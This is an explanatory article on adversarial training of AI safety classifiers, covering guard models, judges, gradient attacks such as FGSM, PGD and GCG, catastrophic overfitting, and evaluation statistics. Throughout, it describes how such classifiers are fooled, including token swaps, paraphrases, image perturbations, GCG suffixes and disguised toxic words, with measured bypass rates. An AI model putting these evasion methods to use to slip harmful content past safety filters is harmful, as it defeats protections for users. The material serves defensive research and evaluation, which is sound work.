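# Adversarial training of safety classifiers, and whether approximate adversarial examples are enough

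## Safety classifiers, adversarial examples and adversarial training

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels a prompt, response or image as harmful or harmless. Chatbot companies use safety classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers, and researchers use them to score the behaviour of other models. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so that the classifier mislabels it, even though the correct label has stayed the same. The change can be small, such as a misspelling, a string of odd characters, a rewording or a faint pattern laid over an image.

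Adversarial training is the usual defence. Developers generate adversarial examples and train the classifier on them with their correct labels, generally mixed with clean (unattacked) inputs. A strong attack evaluates the model many times to search for the most damaging permitted change, and repeating that search throughout training takes a lot of compute. Researchers therefore substitute approximate attacks, which need less. Experiments are needed to determine whether a classifier trained on approximate examples withstands strong attacks, and the answer depends a good deal on how the experimenters made their examples and what they compared the result with.

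### What safety classifiers receive and return

The simplest arrangement puts the classifier before the main model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that reads only the user's prompt, before the chatbot or agent produces any output. The classifier is a language model that generates a label from a fixed list. Each label combines a verdict with a policy category, but for benchmark tests the developers reduce the labels to safe or unsafe. A guard model is a language model, or a vision-language model that also reads images, fine-tuned to classify safety.

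The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen Team that takes a prompt or a response, together with a written safety policy, a list of harm categories and the conversation so far. It returns a verdict (safe, controversial or unsafe), a category and, for responses, whether the main model refused. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that checks each response while the main model is still writing it. The system reads the response alongside its prompt because a response can look innocent alone and harmful in context. Classifiers of this sort typically compute a score first, and a threshold turns the score into a label.

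The Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard both as a live filter and as a feedback signal for training another model to behave more safely. A safety classifier that rates another model's responses is called a judge. Judges now do most of the scoring when researchers test how easily a chatbot gives way to an attack, so their mistakes affect the results of that research. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 responses that attacks had drawn from language models, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample was harder to classify than ordinary traffic because it held only responses that another judge had already flagged. Even so, judges' mistakes could plausibly inflate the measured success rates of attacks. One of the attacks samples up to 10,000 responses per request and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful, so it picks up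 the judge's false alarms, which are then counted as successes.

### Changes that leave the correct label alone

The definition of an adversarial example requires that the correct label stay the same, which is harder to check for harm than for pictures of cats. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by what they must keep intact. Some may make only changes that no human could notice. Others may change anything as long as the content survives. For example, a person who posts an intimate picture of someone to harass them can crop it or add a border, provided the victim remains recognisable. Under the loosest relevant constraint, attackers can start from any input, as long as the result carries some harmful payload. This applies to an attacker who wants dangerous instructions and does not care how the request reads,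 so there may be no original prompt to compare with.

Changing a few characters in a text usually leaves its correct label unchanged. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) altered a few characters in news articles so that a topic classifier mislabelled them, then asked crowd workers to sort the articles. Median human accuracy was 87.49% on the clean versions and 85.71% on the altered ones. Swapping words is more likely to change the correct label. Replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" should change a sentiment classifier's answer. The Qwen Team uses this to build training data, pairing a request to make a bomb with a request to make a cake, which differ by one word but have different correct labels. An attack that makes such a swap hasn't found an error, and a developer who trains on the new text with the old label teaches the classifier something false.

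A written policy settles many of these cases, but not all. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that even human evaluators often disagree about whether a response on a topic such as plagiarism gives general information or usable help. "Label-preserving" is not well defined when people disagree about the label.

### Ten guard models on unseen prompts

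Recent guard models still fail badly on prompts unlike those in the standard tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available guard models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of 145 new prompts written for the study. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but its accuracy was mediocre on both sets.

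This is good evidence of weak generalisation but poor evidence about perturbation, because the new prompts are different texts, not altered copies of the old ones. A typical benchmark prompt asks outright for a script that hijacks a computer to mine cryptocurrency, while a typical new one comes from a self-described vendor employee who asks how to get into the vendor database. Subject, wording and difficulty all change together, so nobody can tell which change lowered the classifier's accuracy. Young acknowledges this, listing distribution shift and overfitting to prompt styles among the possible causes.

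Some of the labels are also debatable. In one sample prompt from the social-engineering category, a customer pleads for a late refund because a grandmother has died. A shop might want its chatbot to refuse, but letting the message through is hardly a failure for a safety classifier.

The new prompts also have a different mix of labels. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 (93%) called for refusal, compared with roughly 800 of the 1,300 public ones (62%). (The counts are approximate because the sources that Young lists add up to 1,545 prompts, a hundred more than the stated total.) That change alone lowers a permissive classifier's accuracy, and it accounts for practically all of the drop in Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, from 51.1% to 24.8%. The published totals imply that Llama Guard caught about 21% or 22% of the harmful prompts in the public part and between 19% and 27% in the new part. By the same arithmetic,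 Qwen3Guard-8B did get much worse at detecting harmful prompts, falling from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

To isolate the effect of a change in wording, an experimenter has to show the classifier the same content in both wordings. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) did this with paraphrases of chatbot responses. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, low enough to be labelled unsafe. Across six guard models, between 36% and 75% of the responses that a model had confidently labelled unsafe had at least one paraphrase that flipped the label, compared with under 1% of those confidently labelled safe. The exact rates deserve little weight, because the unsafe group was probably small (the lowest rate, 35.71%, matches 5 out of 14) and another language model checked that the paraphrases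 kept their meaning.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used human annotators to check whether restyling a chatbot response changes its correct label. A language model rewrote responses in other styles, and the annotators labeled the new versions without seeing the original labels. Their agreement with the original labels was between 0.99 and 1.0. The judge that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses (12%) in their original form and 18 (36%) when they were rewritten to read like stories. Llama Guard 3's results barely changed on the same texts. The weakness is therefore real, but it varies a lot between classifiers.

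### The objective and the gradient attacks

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small, where $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label and the loss a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form by putting an attacker inside the average:

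$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of permitted changes. For images it is usually a box, in which each pixel value may rise or fall by at most $\varepsilon$. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the permitted change that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on those worst cases. For text, Zaremba and colleagues write the same objective with a set of label-preserving transformations in place of $\delta$. They note that its main weakness is that the developer has to know the set in advance. Attackers can invent transformations outside it.

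If training found the exact inner maximum and brought the resulting loss close to zero, no permitted change to an input could fool the classifier. Real training never finds the exact maximum. Every practical attack searches for it, and approximate attacks do so with less compute.

The cheapest attempt that still uses the classifier's own gradient takes a single step. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ records how fast the loss rises as each input feature increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every feature by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss:

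$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

A close relative, the fast gradient method (FGM), keeps the proportions of the gradient and limits the total length of the step: $x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$, with $g$ for the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the permitted set:

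$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ denotes projection back into the allowed set. For each training example, ten-step PGD needs ten forward and backward passes through the network, while FGSM needs one. Both also require the ordinary training update.

For adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and attacked inputs equal weight in the loss. They generated new attacks throughout training to target the network as it changed. On handwritten digits, the error rate under FGSM attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

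### One linear classifier, worked through

A toy classifier has three features with weights (2, −1, 0.5). It adds up the weighted features to get a harm score and labels the input harmful when the score is above zero. Suppose a harmful input scores 1.0, and the attacker may change each feature by at most 0.3.

The attacker wants a lower score, so the first feature should go down, the second up and the third down. Together the moves lower the score by

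$$0.3 \times (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.05$$

and the score lands at −0.05. The label flips to harmless.

An attacker without the gradient could instead move each feature by 0.3 in a random direction. Only one of the eight possible combinations of directions works, because even the second-best, which gets only the third feature wrong, lowers the score by 0.75 and leaves it at 0.25, still harmful. Ten independent draws find the working combination with probability $1 - (7/8)^{10}$, or about 74%, but they require ten evaluations of the classifier, whereas the gradient step always succeeds. If the attacker draws uniformly from the whole box instead of just its corners, the chance of success per draw falls to about one in ten thousand.

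Random search gets worse as the number of features grows. With $n$ features of similar weight, the sign step moves the score by an amount proportional to $n$, while a random pattern typically moves it by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, because most of the increases and decreases cancel. At 10,000 features, that is a hundredfold difference. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar weakness in training on random changes. A network trained on random shifts of $\pm\varepsilon$ per pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, hardly better than the 89.4% for a network trained only on unaltered inputs.

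One step is exact in the toy case because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the best change to one feature doesn't depend on the change to another. In a deep network, the gradient describes only the area immediately around the starting point. Many common networks are piecewise linear, and a full-size step can cross many of the pieces, so the gradient may have changed by the end of the step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the FGSM direction crosses significantly more pieces than a random direction does.

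PGD recomputes the gradient after each step. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD does about as well as any attack that relies on gradients alone. The result doesn't prove this, and it comes from small images. An attacker can change every pixel of an image very slightly, but text can't be changed this way.

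### Estimating what a token swap does

Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a vector, its embedding. An attacker can only replace a token with another one, not shift it by an amount such as 0.3. For a prompt of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about five million possible single replacements, and testing each one on the classifier would take a forward pass.

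Ebrahimi and colleagues showed how to rank all of them after one forward and one backward pass. They worked with characters; Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, wrote the estimate in terms of embeddings. If the token at position $i$ has embedding $e_i$ and the candidate has embedding $e'$, then the loss changes by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx (e' - e_i)^{\top} \, \nabla_{e_i} L$$

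To estimate the rise, the attacker multiplies the difference between the two embeddings by the gradient at that position, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. With a difference of (0.5, −1) and a gradient of (0.4, −0.2), the estimated rise is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The attacker computes this for every token in the vocabulary and picks the one with the largest value.

Using the gradient to estimate how replacing a token changes the loss relies on the same linear approximation as FGSM, but the approximation is less accurate here because the two tokens' embeddings may be far apart and the loss may curve a lot between them. Stronger attacks such as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) therefore use the estimate only to shortlist replacements, which they then test on the model itself.

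### Six ways to make an attack cheaper

The most familiar way to reduce the compute needed to generate adversarial examples is to take fewer steps, such as using FGSM instead of PGD, or one round of token swaps instead of a long search. The classifier may then learn to resist single-step attacks and little else. In image training, this failure sometimes appears suddenly.

Developers of text classifiers can also perturb the embeddings instead of the tokens. Embeddings are continuous, so FGM and PGD work on them. But the perturbed embeddings usually match no real token, so the classifier trains partly on inputs that no attacker could type. Random sampling doesn't use the gradient at all. It takes almost no compute per example, but the toy classifier shows what is lost by ignoring the gradient.

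A smaller surrogate model can replace the classifier during the attack. This works only if examples carry over between models, which they sometimes do very well. Wallace and colleagues searched for single words that would mislead two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The words they found for one class of sentence pairs cut the accuracy of a third model, not used in the search, by 90 percentage points on average.

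Saved examples come from an attack that ran once, perhaps against an earlier version of the classifier. They are easy to reuse, but Gilmer and colleagues explain their weakness in terms of who moves first, the attacker or the defender. An attack that ignores the defender's current model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can learn. A real attacker moves second, with access to the finished classifier.

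The last substitute is text written by another language model, which can paraphrase a prompt, put it in a story or invent a new pretext. This text is fluent and looks much more like what people send. But the model may have no information about the classifier's weaknesses, and its text can differ enough from the original prompt to change the correct label.

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared three methods that need little compute, using a news-topic classifier rather than a safety classifier. To generate gradient-guided training examples quickly, they made all the most promising character changes at once after a single backward pass. At test time, they attacked the classifier with a stronger search that recomputed the gradient as it went.

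| Training examples | Error on clean data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Clean plus random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Clean plus perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Clean plus gradient-guided character changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real character changes chosen by gradient worked best by a wide margin, while training on random ones achieved almost nothing. But 69% of attacks still succeeded against the best classifier, so it is not safe in practice. Nobody tried training on the full search, so the comparison doesn't show how much better that would have been.

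### How to judge a gain

When someone has trained on the strong attack too, a simple ratio expresses what the cheap one achieved. Write $A$ for the attack success rate, the share of inputs classified correctly before an attack that the classifier misclassifies after it. Then

$$\text{share of benefit} = \frac{A_{\text{baseline}} - A_{\text{cheap}}}{A_{\text{baseline}} - A_{\text{strong}}}$$

Suppose 60% of attacks succeed against the baseline classifier, 30% against one trained with a low-compute attack, and 20% against one trained with a high-compute attack. The low-compute attack has then provided three quarters of the benefit, because it reduced the success rate by 30 percentage points out of a possible 40. All three rates have to come from the same test attack.

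Adversarial training usually adds examples and training steps, and either could help by itself. The right baseline is therefore a classifier trained on the same additional data for the same number of steps, but without the attack. Training another classifier on randomly altered examples is also useful, because it shows whether searching for damaging changes helped more than variety alone.

A classifier can also appear robust without being accurate. For example, one that labels everything harmful never lets a harmful prompt through, however the attacker changes it. Pinneri and Louizos found a mild bias in the opposite direction when they trained guard models to give each paraphrase in a group the group's average score. Labels flipped less often, but partly because scores had drifted towards safe, and accuracy on a standard benchmark fell. Evaluations therefore need to report clean accuracy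 alongside attack success.

Clean accuracy alone can hide a shift in the threshold. Qwen3Guard uses the same underlying model in two modes, a strict mode that counts controversial content as unsafe and a loose mode that counts it as safe. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of user prompts, the 8B version has an F1 score (a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms) of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another benchmark of user prompts, the order reverses, with 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. A stricter threshold will nearly always lower the success of attacks that try to get harmful content classified as harmless, so a fair comparison fixes the rate of false alarms first. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025),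 which covers the previous version of that system, describes searching for the combination of thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms under set limits.

The test attack should be adaptive, meaning that the experimenter runs it afresh against the trained classifier. Replaying examples saved from the baseline makes the defence look stronger than it is, for the reason Gilmer and colleagues give. A fresh attack can also be too weak. In the digit experiment, FGSM run afresh on the adversarially trained network produced 17.9% errors, while FGSM examples carried over from the original network produced 19.6%. The higher error rate on the old examples shows that the fresh attack missed some of the network's weaknesses, so 17.9% understates the problem.

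Last comes sample size. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30% of prompts against the baseline and on 20% against the adversarially trained classifier, with $n$ independent prompts for each. The usual test divides the difference by its standard error, using the average rate of 25%:

$$z = \frac{0.30 - 0.20}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 / n}}$$

A drop of a third in attack success is significant at the two-sided 5% level if $z$ exceeds 1.96. With 100 prompts per model, $z$ is 1.63 (p ≈ 0.10), so the drop could well be due to chance. With 400, it is 3.27 (p ≈ 0.001). Significance requires at least 145 prompts per model, which is the size of Young's new set. A study that wants an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of this size needs about 294 per model. These figures assume independent prompts, so ten variants of each of 40 requests do not count as 400 prompts.

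Experimenters can do better by giving both classifiers the same prompts and using McNemar's test, as Young did. The test uses only the prompts on which the two classifiers differ. Let $b$ be the number on which the attack succeeds against only the baseline, and $c$ the number on which it succeeds against only the trained classifier. The drop is significant if $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ exceeds 3.84. With 100 shared prompts and the same success rates of 30% and 20%, $b - c$ is always 10. If $b = 15$ and $c = 5$, the statistic is 5.0 and the drop is significant. If $b = 25$ and $c = 15$, it is 2.5 and the drop is not significant. Papers rarely publish these counts with their success rates, so readers often have to use the cruder test.

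Both tests treat the two classifiers as fixed, so they do not account for random variation between training runs with the same recipe. Measuring that variation requires repeating the training.

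## Image safety classifiers and the choice between one gradient step and many

Researchers first compared one-step and many-step training on ordinary image classifiers, which sort small photographs into classes such as ships and frogs. Image safety classifiers take the same kind of input, and attackers can run the same gradient attacks on them, but far fewer people have tried to train them adversarially.

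### From one step to many, and back to one

The FGSM training that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced also reduced the error rate on clean digits, from 0.94% to an average of 0.78%, when combined with a larger network and longer training. But they had tested robustness only against FGSM attacks. Within two years, other researchers had used multi-step attacks to defeat networks trained this way.

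Mądry and colleagues responded by training on PGD examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network correctly classified about 46% of test images under the strongest attacks they tried. This share, called robust accuracy, exceeded 89% on handwritten digits. Training the CIFAR-10 network took nearly 83 hours on a single graphics card.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to a single FGSM step, but first shifted each pixel by a random amount within the permitted range. After the step, they clipped the result to that range. They also used two standard techniques to speed up training, a learning rate that rises and then falls and lower-precision arithmetic. They applied both to PGD training as well, so the rows below are comparable. Each pixel could change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, written 8/255.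 They tested each trained network against a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
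| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The ratio of robust to clean accuracy implies that attacks succeeded on roughly 45% of the images the best one-step network had classified correctly, compared with 39% for the PGD network. If nearly every attack succeeds against an undefended network, one-step training achieved about 89% of the reduction in attack success that seven-step training did, in 18% of the time.

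Wong and colleagues call one-step and PGD adversarial training equally effective. That fits the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry's team had published for PGD on a different network, but in Wong and colleagues' own experiments, PGD did 4.6 percentage points better than the best one-step run. With 10,000 test images, that gap is far too large to be sampling noise. The time saved by one-step training also depends on the target accuracy. To reach 45% robust accuracy, one-step training took 6.3 minutes and PGD took 17.5, less than three times as long.

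Wong and colleagues could calculate the exact robustness of small digit classifiers, rather than estimate it with attacks, using a method that proves whether any permitted change flips the label. When each pixel's brightness could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained with one-step attacks was provably correct on 96.8% of images and the network trained with PGD on 96.7%. One-step training can therefore produce real robustness, at least on an easy task.

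### How robustness collapses

The two zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes very good at resisting the one-step attack it trains on but loses all resistance to multi-step attacks.

Early in training, the loss around each image rises at a nearly constant slope, so one full-size step ends close to the worst permitted point, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD is similar. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) found that training then lowers the loss where full-size steps land, but not everywhere in between. This bends the loss surface, creating a pocket of high loss between the clean image and its FGSM version. The network at first classifies points in the pocket correctly, but misclassifies them a few updates later. FGSM jumps over the pocket, while PGD takes smaller steps and lands inside it. One collapsed network,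 trained on steps of 8/255, kept high accuracy against an FGSM step of 6/255 but did much worse against a step of only 2/255.

Once this has happened, FGSM no longer finds mistakes to correct. The network is in effect training on clean images, and its clean accuracy improves. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% over one epoch (a full pass through the training data). Checkpoints saved every 25 batches narrowed the drop to about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch. During the 200 to 300 batches before the drop, the direction of the FGSM step gradually diverged from the direction that PGD took. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.79 to 0.32.

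A developer who tests only with a weak attack will miss this failure. In Pan's runs, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from earlier in training. Moving from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, so minimising that loss does little to move the weights back. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) instead links the collapse to the disappearance of features that help the network recognise several classes. Both accounts could be true, since one describes the weights and the other describes what the network computes with them.

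### Keeping one-step training stable

Wong and colleagues argue that the random start helps because it varies the size of the changes. A full step from the clean image moves practically every pixel up or down by 8 levels, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Their experiment with a step of 16/255 supports this. A step that long carries every pixel to the edge of the permitted range wherever it started, which removes the variety, and robustness fell to zero despite the random start.

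A simpler method is early stopping, in which the developer measures PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stops when it drops. This preserved some robustness in the network whose attacks started from clean images, but its 38.86% robust accuracy and 71.14% clean accuracy were both well below those of the random-start network. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) introduced GradAlign, which penalises the network when gradients at neighbouring points differ in direction, to keep the loss surface from bending. GradAlign prevented the collapse, even with larger permitted changes to the images, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM.

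Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reran about twenty fast methods with the same network, training schedule and data. They trained each method three times and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. For every run they kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, so all the methods had a form of early stopping. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, with standard deviations across runs.

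| Method | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 33 |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 32 |
| FGSM from a wider random start (N-FGSM) | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 94 |
| LIET, a newer one-step method | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 43 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 |

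The plain random start is unreliable, with a standard deviation of more than five points. LIET, which Pan and Yao helped to develop, comes within half a point of the best PGD result and takes 37% as long. The half-point difference is small but probably real (t ≈ 4.1 with three runs each). On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection, LIET scored 19.88% and PGD 19.77%, a difference too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD. On CIFAR-10, they surpass it only when PGD is run without weight averaging, which takes little extra compute and which the fast methods also used.

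These methods were mostly developed on the same few photograph collections, and some fail elsewhere. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, Teymourian and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 1.90% for N-FGSM, which does well in the table above. Their own method, SORA, reached 35.54%. It shortens the attack step when the loss surface bends. Let $g$ be the gradient before the step, $p$ its sign and $g'$ the gradient after the step. The longest step allowed is

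$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max}, \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right), \qquad v = \frac{p^{\top} g'}{\lVert g \rVert_1}$$

On a perfectly straight slope, $g'$ equals $g$, so $v$ is 1 and the limit on the step's length is at its maximum. With Teymourian and colleagues' settings ($\alpha_0 = 0.02$ and a maximum of 16/255), the limit falls to about 10/255 when $v$ is 0.5 and about 5/255 when $v$ is 0. SORA then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and this limit. Ordinary training already computes nearly everything the formula needs, and SORA reuses a running average of $v$ from earlier batches, so the adjustment adds almost no time.

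Pan's remedy for collapse is to replace the current weights with their running average if PGD accuracy on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value. Pan added this reset to a one-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs. With it, none of the four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack in about half the training time of PGD. Only one of the four runs triggered a reset, though. The best evidence that the reset helps is a repeat of that run with a threshold of 10 points instead of 8. The reset came one epoch later, and robust accuracy ended at 7.94% instead of 50.61%. Pan notes that four successes are still compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%.

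The results on medical images are the most relevant warning for safety classifiers. A developer who applies one-step training to a new kind of image can't assume that a random start will still work, and should test the classifier with a many-step attack throughout training.

### Image safety classifiers without adversarial training

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) collected about 10,000 images, roughly half of them AI-generated, and labelled them by hand as safe or unsafe. They evaluated five conventional image classifiers and three vision-language models (LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V), whose written answers a smaller model converted into labels. They left GPT-4V out of the robustness test because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to its gradients.

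For each of the other seven classifiers, Qu and colleagues attacked only images it had labelled correctly, so robust accuracy here is one minus the attack success rate. The attacks could change each pixel by at most about 2.5 of 255 levels, a third of the limit in the CIFAR-10 experiments. They used random noise, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates the shortest route across the classifier's decision boundary. These are the results for real photographs.

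| Classifier | Noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 100.0% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| Q16 | 100.0% | 49.7% | 0.2% | 17.0% |
| SD_Filter | 100.0% | 60.3% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| NSFW_Detector | 99.9% | 60.3% | 0.1% | 42.3% |
| MultiHeaded | 100.0% | 70.7% | 0.1% | 32.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 16.3% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 78.4% | 71.2% | 45.8% |

Qu and colleagues rank the classifiers by their average over the four columns and find NudeNet the weakest, at 29.9%. NudeNet is the only one whose developers trained it from scratch, on 160,000 labelled images. The other four conventional classifiers build on CLIP, which was pre-trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, so Qu and colleagues infer that pre-training improves robustness. The FGSM results support this, but PGD defeats all five conventional classifiers almost every time. The average hides PGD's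 success because it also includes random noise, which rarely fools them.

The vision-language models appear more robust, but the PGD results overstate this. DeepFool fooled LLaVA on more images than PGD did under the same limit on pixel changes, so PGD must have missed many changes that would fool the model. LLaVA's robust accuracy is therefore at most 45.8%, and InstructBLIP's is at most 16.3%.

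AI-generated images were generally easier to attack. Under FGSM, Q16's robust accuracy was 49.7% on photographs and 31.3% on generated images, and NSFW_Detector's was 60.3% and 45.1%.

Qu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA on 80% of their labelled images. The new classifier, PerspectiveVision, had a robust accuracy of 92.6% under PGD and 93.6% under DeepFool on held-out images from the same collection. The training set contained no adversarial examples, so ordinary fine-tuning on relevant data can greatly raise measured robustness. Some of the improvement may not be real, because fine-tuning can make a model so confident that its loss hardly responds to small changes in the image. Gradient attacks then fail even where damaging changes exist. Testing with an attack that doesn't use gradients would help rule this out.

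Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, tested Meta's guard model for conversations about images. They ran PGD on the images in 100 harmful conversations to try to make the model answer "safe". When it judged the user's prompt, it passed 21% of the harmful cases with no attack, 70% with changes of up to 8/255, and 82% with changes of up to 128/255. They included the larger changes to represent an attacker who adds an image only to fool the classifier. Changes that large can ruin a picture, and if the harm lies in the picture, the correct label may change too, so the 8/255 figure is the better measure of adversarial examples in the strict sense.

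The model was much harder to fool when it judged the chatbot's response, passing 6% as safe without an attack, 22% at 8/255 and 27% at 128/255. Chi and colleagues think this is because it relies mainly on the text of the response, which the attacker's image does not change. The text can also be attacked. In a separate test on 100 text-only conversations, adding a GCG suffix to the response raised the share passed as safe from 16% to 75%. That attack is difficult in practice because the attacker has to make the chatbot write the suffix.

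Meta recommends checking both prompts and responses, limiting image access in safety-critical applications and using adversarial training to make the classifier more robust. Chi and colleagues did not try adversarial training, so they do not estimate how much it would help.

### A filter trained partly on perturbed images

*Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web* (Muneer and Woo, 2025) includes adversarial examples in the training set of an image filter. The filter takes a prompt and the image generated from it as input. The dataset has a million prompt-image pairs, half of them safe. Of the unsafe pairs, 20,000 contain perturbations produced with MMA-Diffusion, an attack on both text and images.

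MMA-Diffusion attacks succeeded against the new filter 2.22% of the time, compared with 54.20% to 75.10% for three existing filters. Muneer and Woo credit their adversarial training and the filter's ability to use context. But they changed the architecture, training data and inputs together, and the perturbed pairs make up only 2% of the dataset. They did not train the same filter without those pairs, so the pairs' contribution is unknown. PerspectiveVision made gains without any adversarial examples, so new data is a plausible explanation for at least part of the difference.

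The test also favours the new filter, since the filter gains most against the attack that produced its training examples. Against three other attacks, which changed only the text, the older filters already let through less than 4%. The results for two of those attacks are also hard to interpret, because the attack success rate against the new filter is lower with four prompts than with one, although extra attempts should only help an attacker.

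Neither Qu, Chi and their colleagues nor Muneer and Woo compared one-step with many-step training on an image safety classifier. To compare them directly, researchers could fine-tune four copies of one guard model on the same images, one each with no attack, random noise, one gradient step from a random start, and seven-step PGD. They would then run new attacks against each copy, with all four set to the same false-alarm rate. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 Vision for 3,600 training steps. Over that many steps, one-step training would need 7,200 forward-backward passes (two per training step), and seven-step PGD would need 28,800 (eight per step).

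## Toxicity classifiers trained on one-step perturbations or on completed attacks

A toxicity classifier is a safety classifier that detects insults, threats and hate speech, usually in online comments. Its developers can train it on embeddings perturbed with FGM. They can also run complete attacks and train it on the altered texts that fooled it.

### Disguising a list of toxic words

Early work altered text without using the classifier. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, assumed a user who knows only which kinds of comment get flagged. They fitted a simple word-counting model to a large set of labelled comments and kept the 50,000 words most strongly associated with toxicity. When one of these words appeared in a test comment, they scrambled its letters, swapped in lookalike characters or replaced it with a similarly spelled word.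 They also added repeated sequences of harmless words to the end of comments to dilute the toxicity. Ten people rated the original and altered versions of 200 comments, and the ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly.

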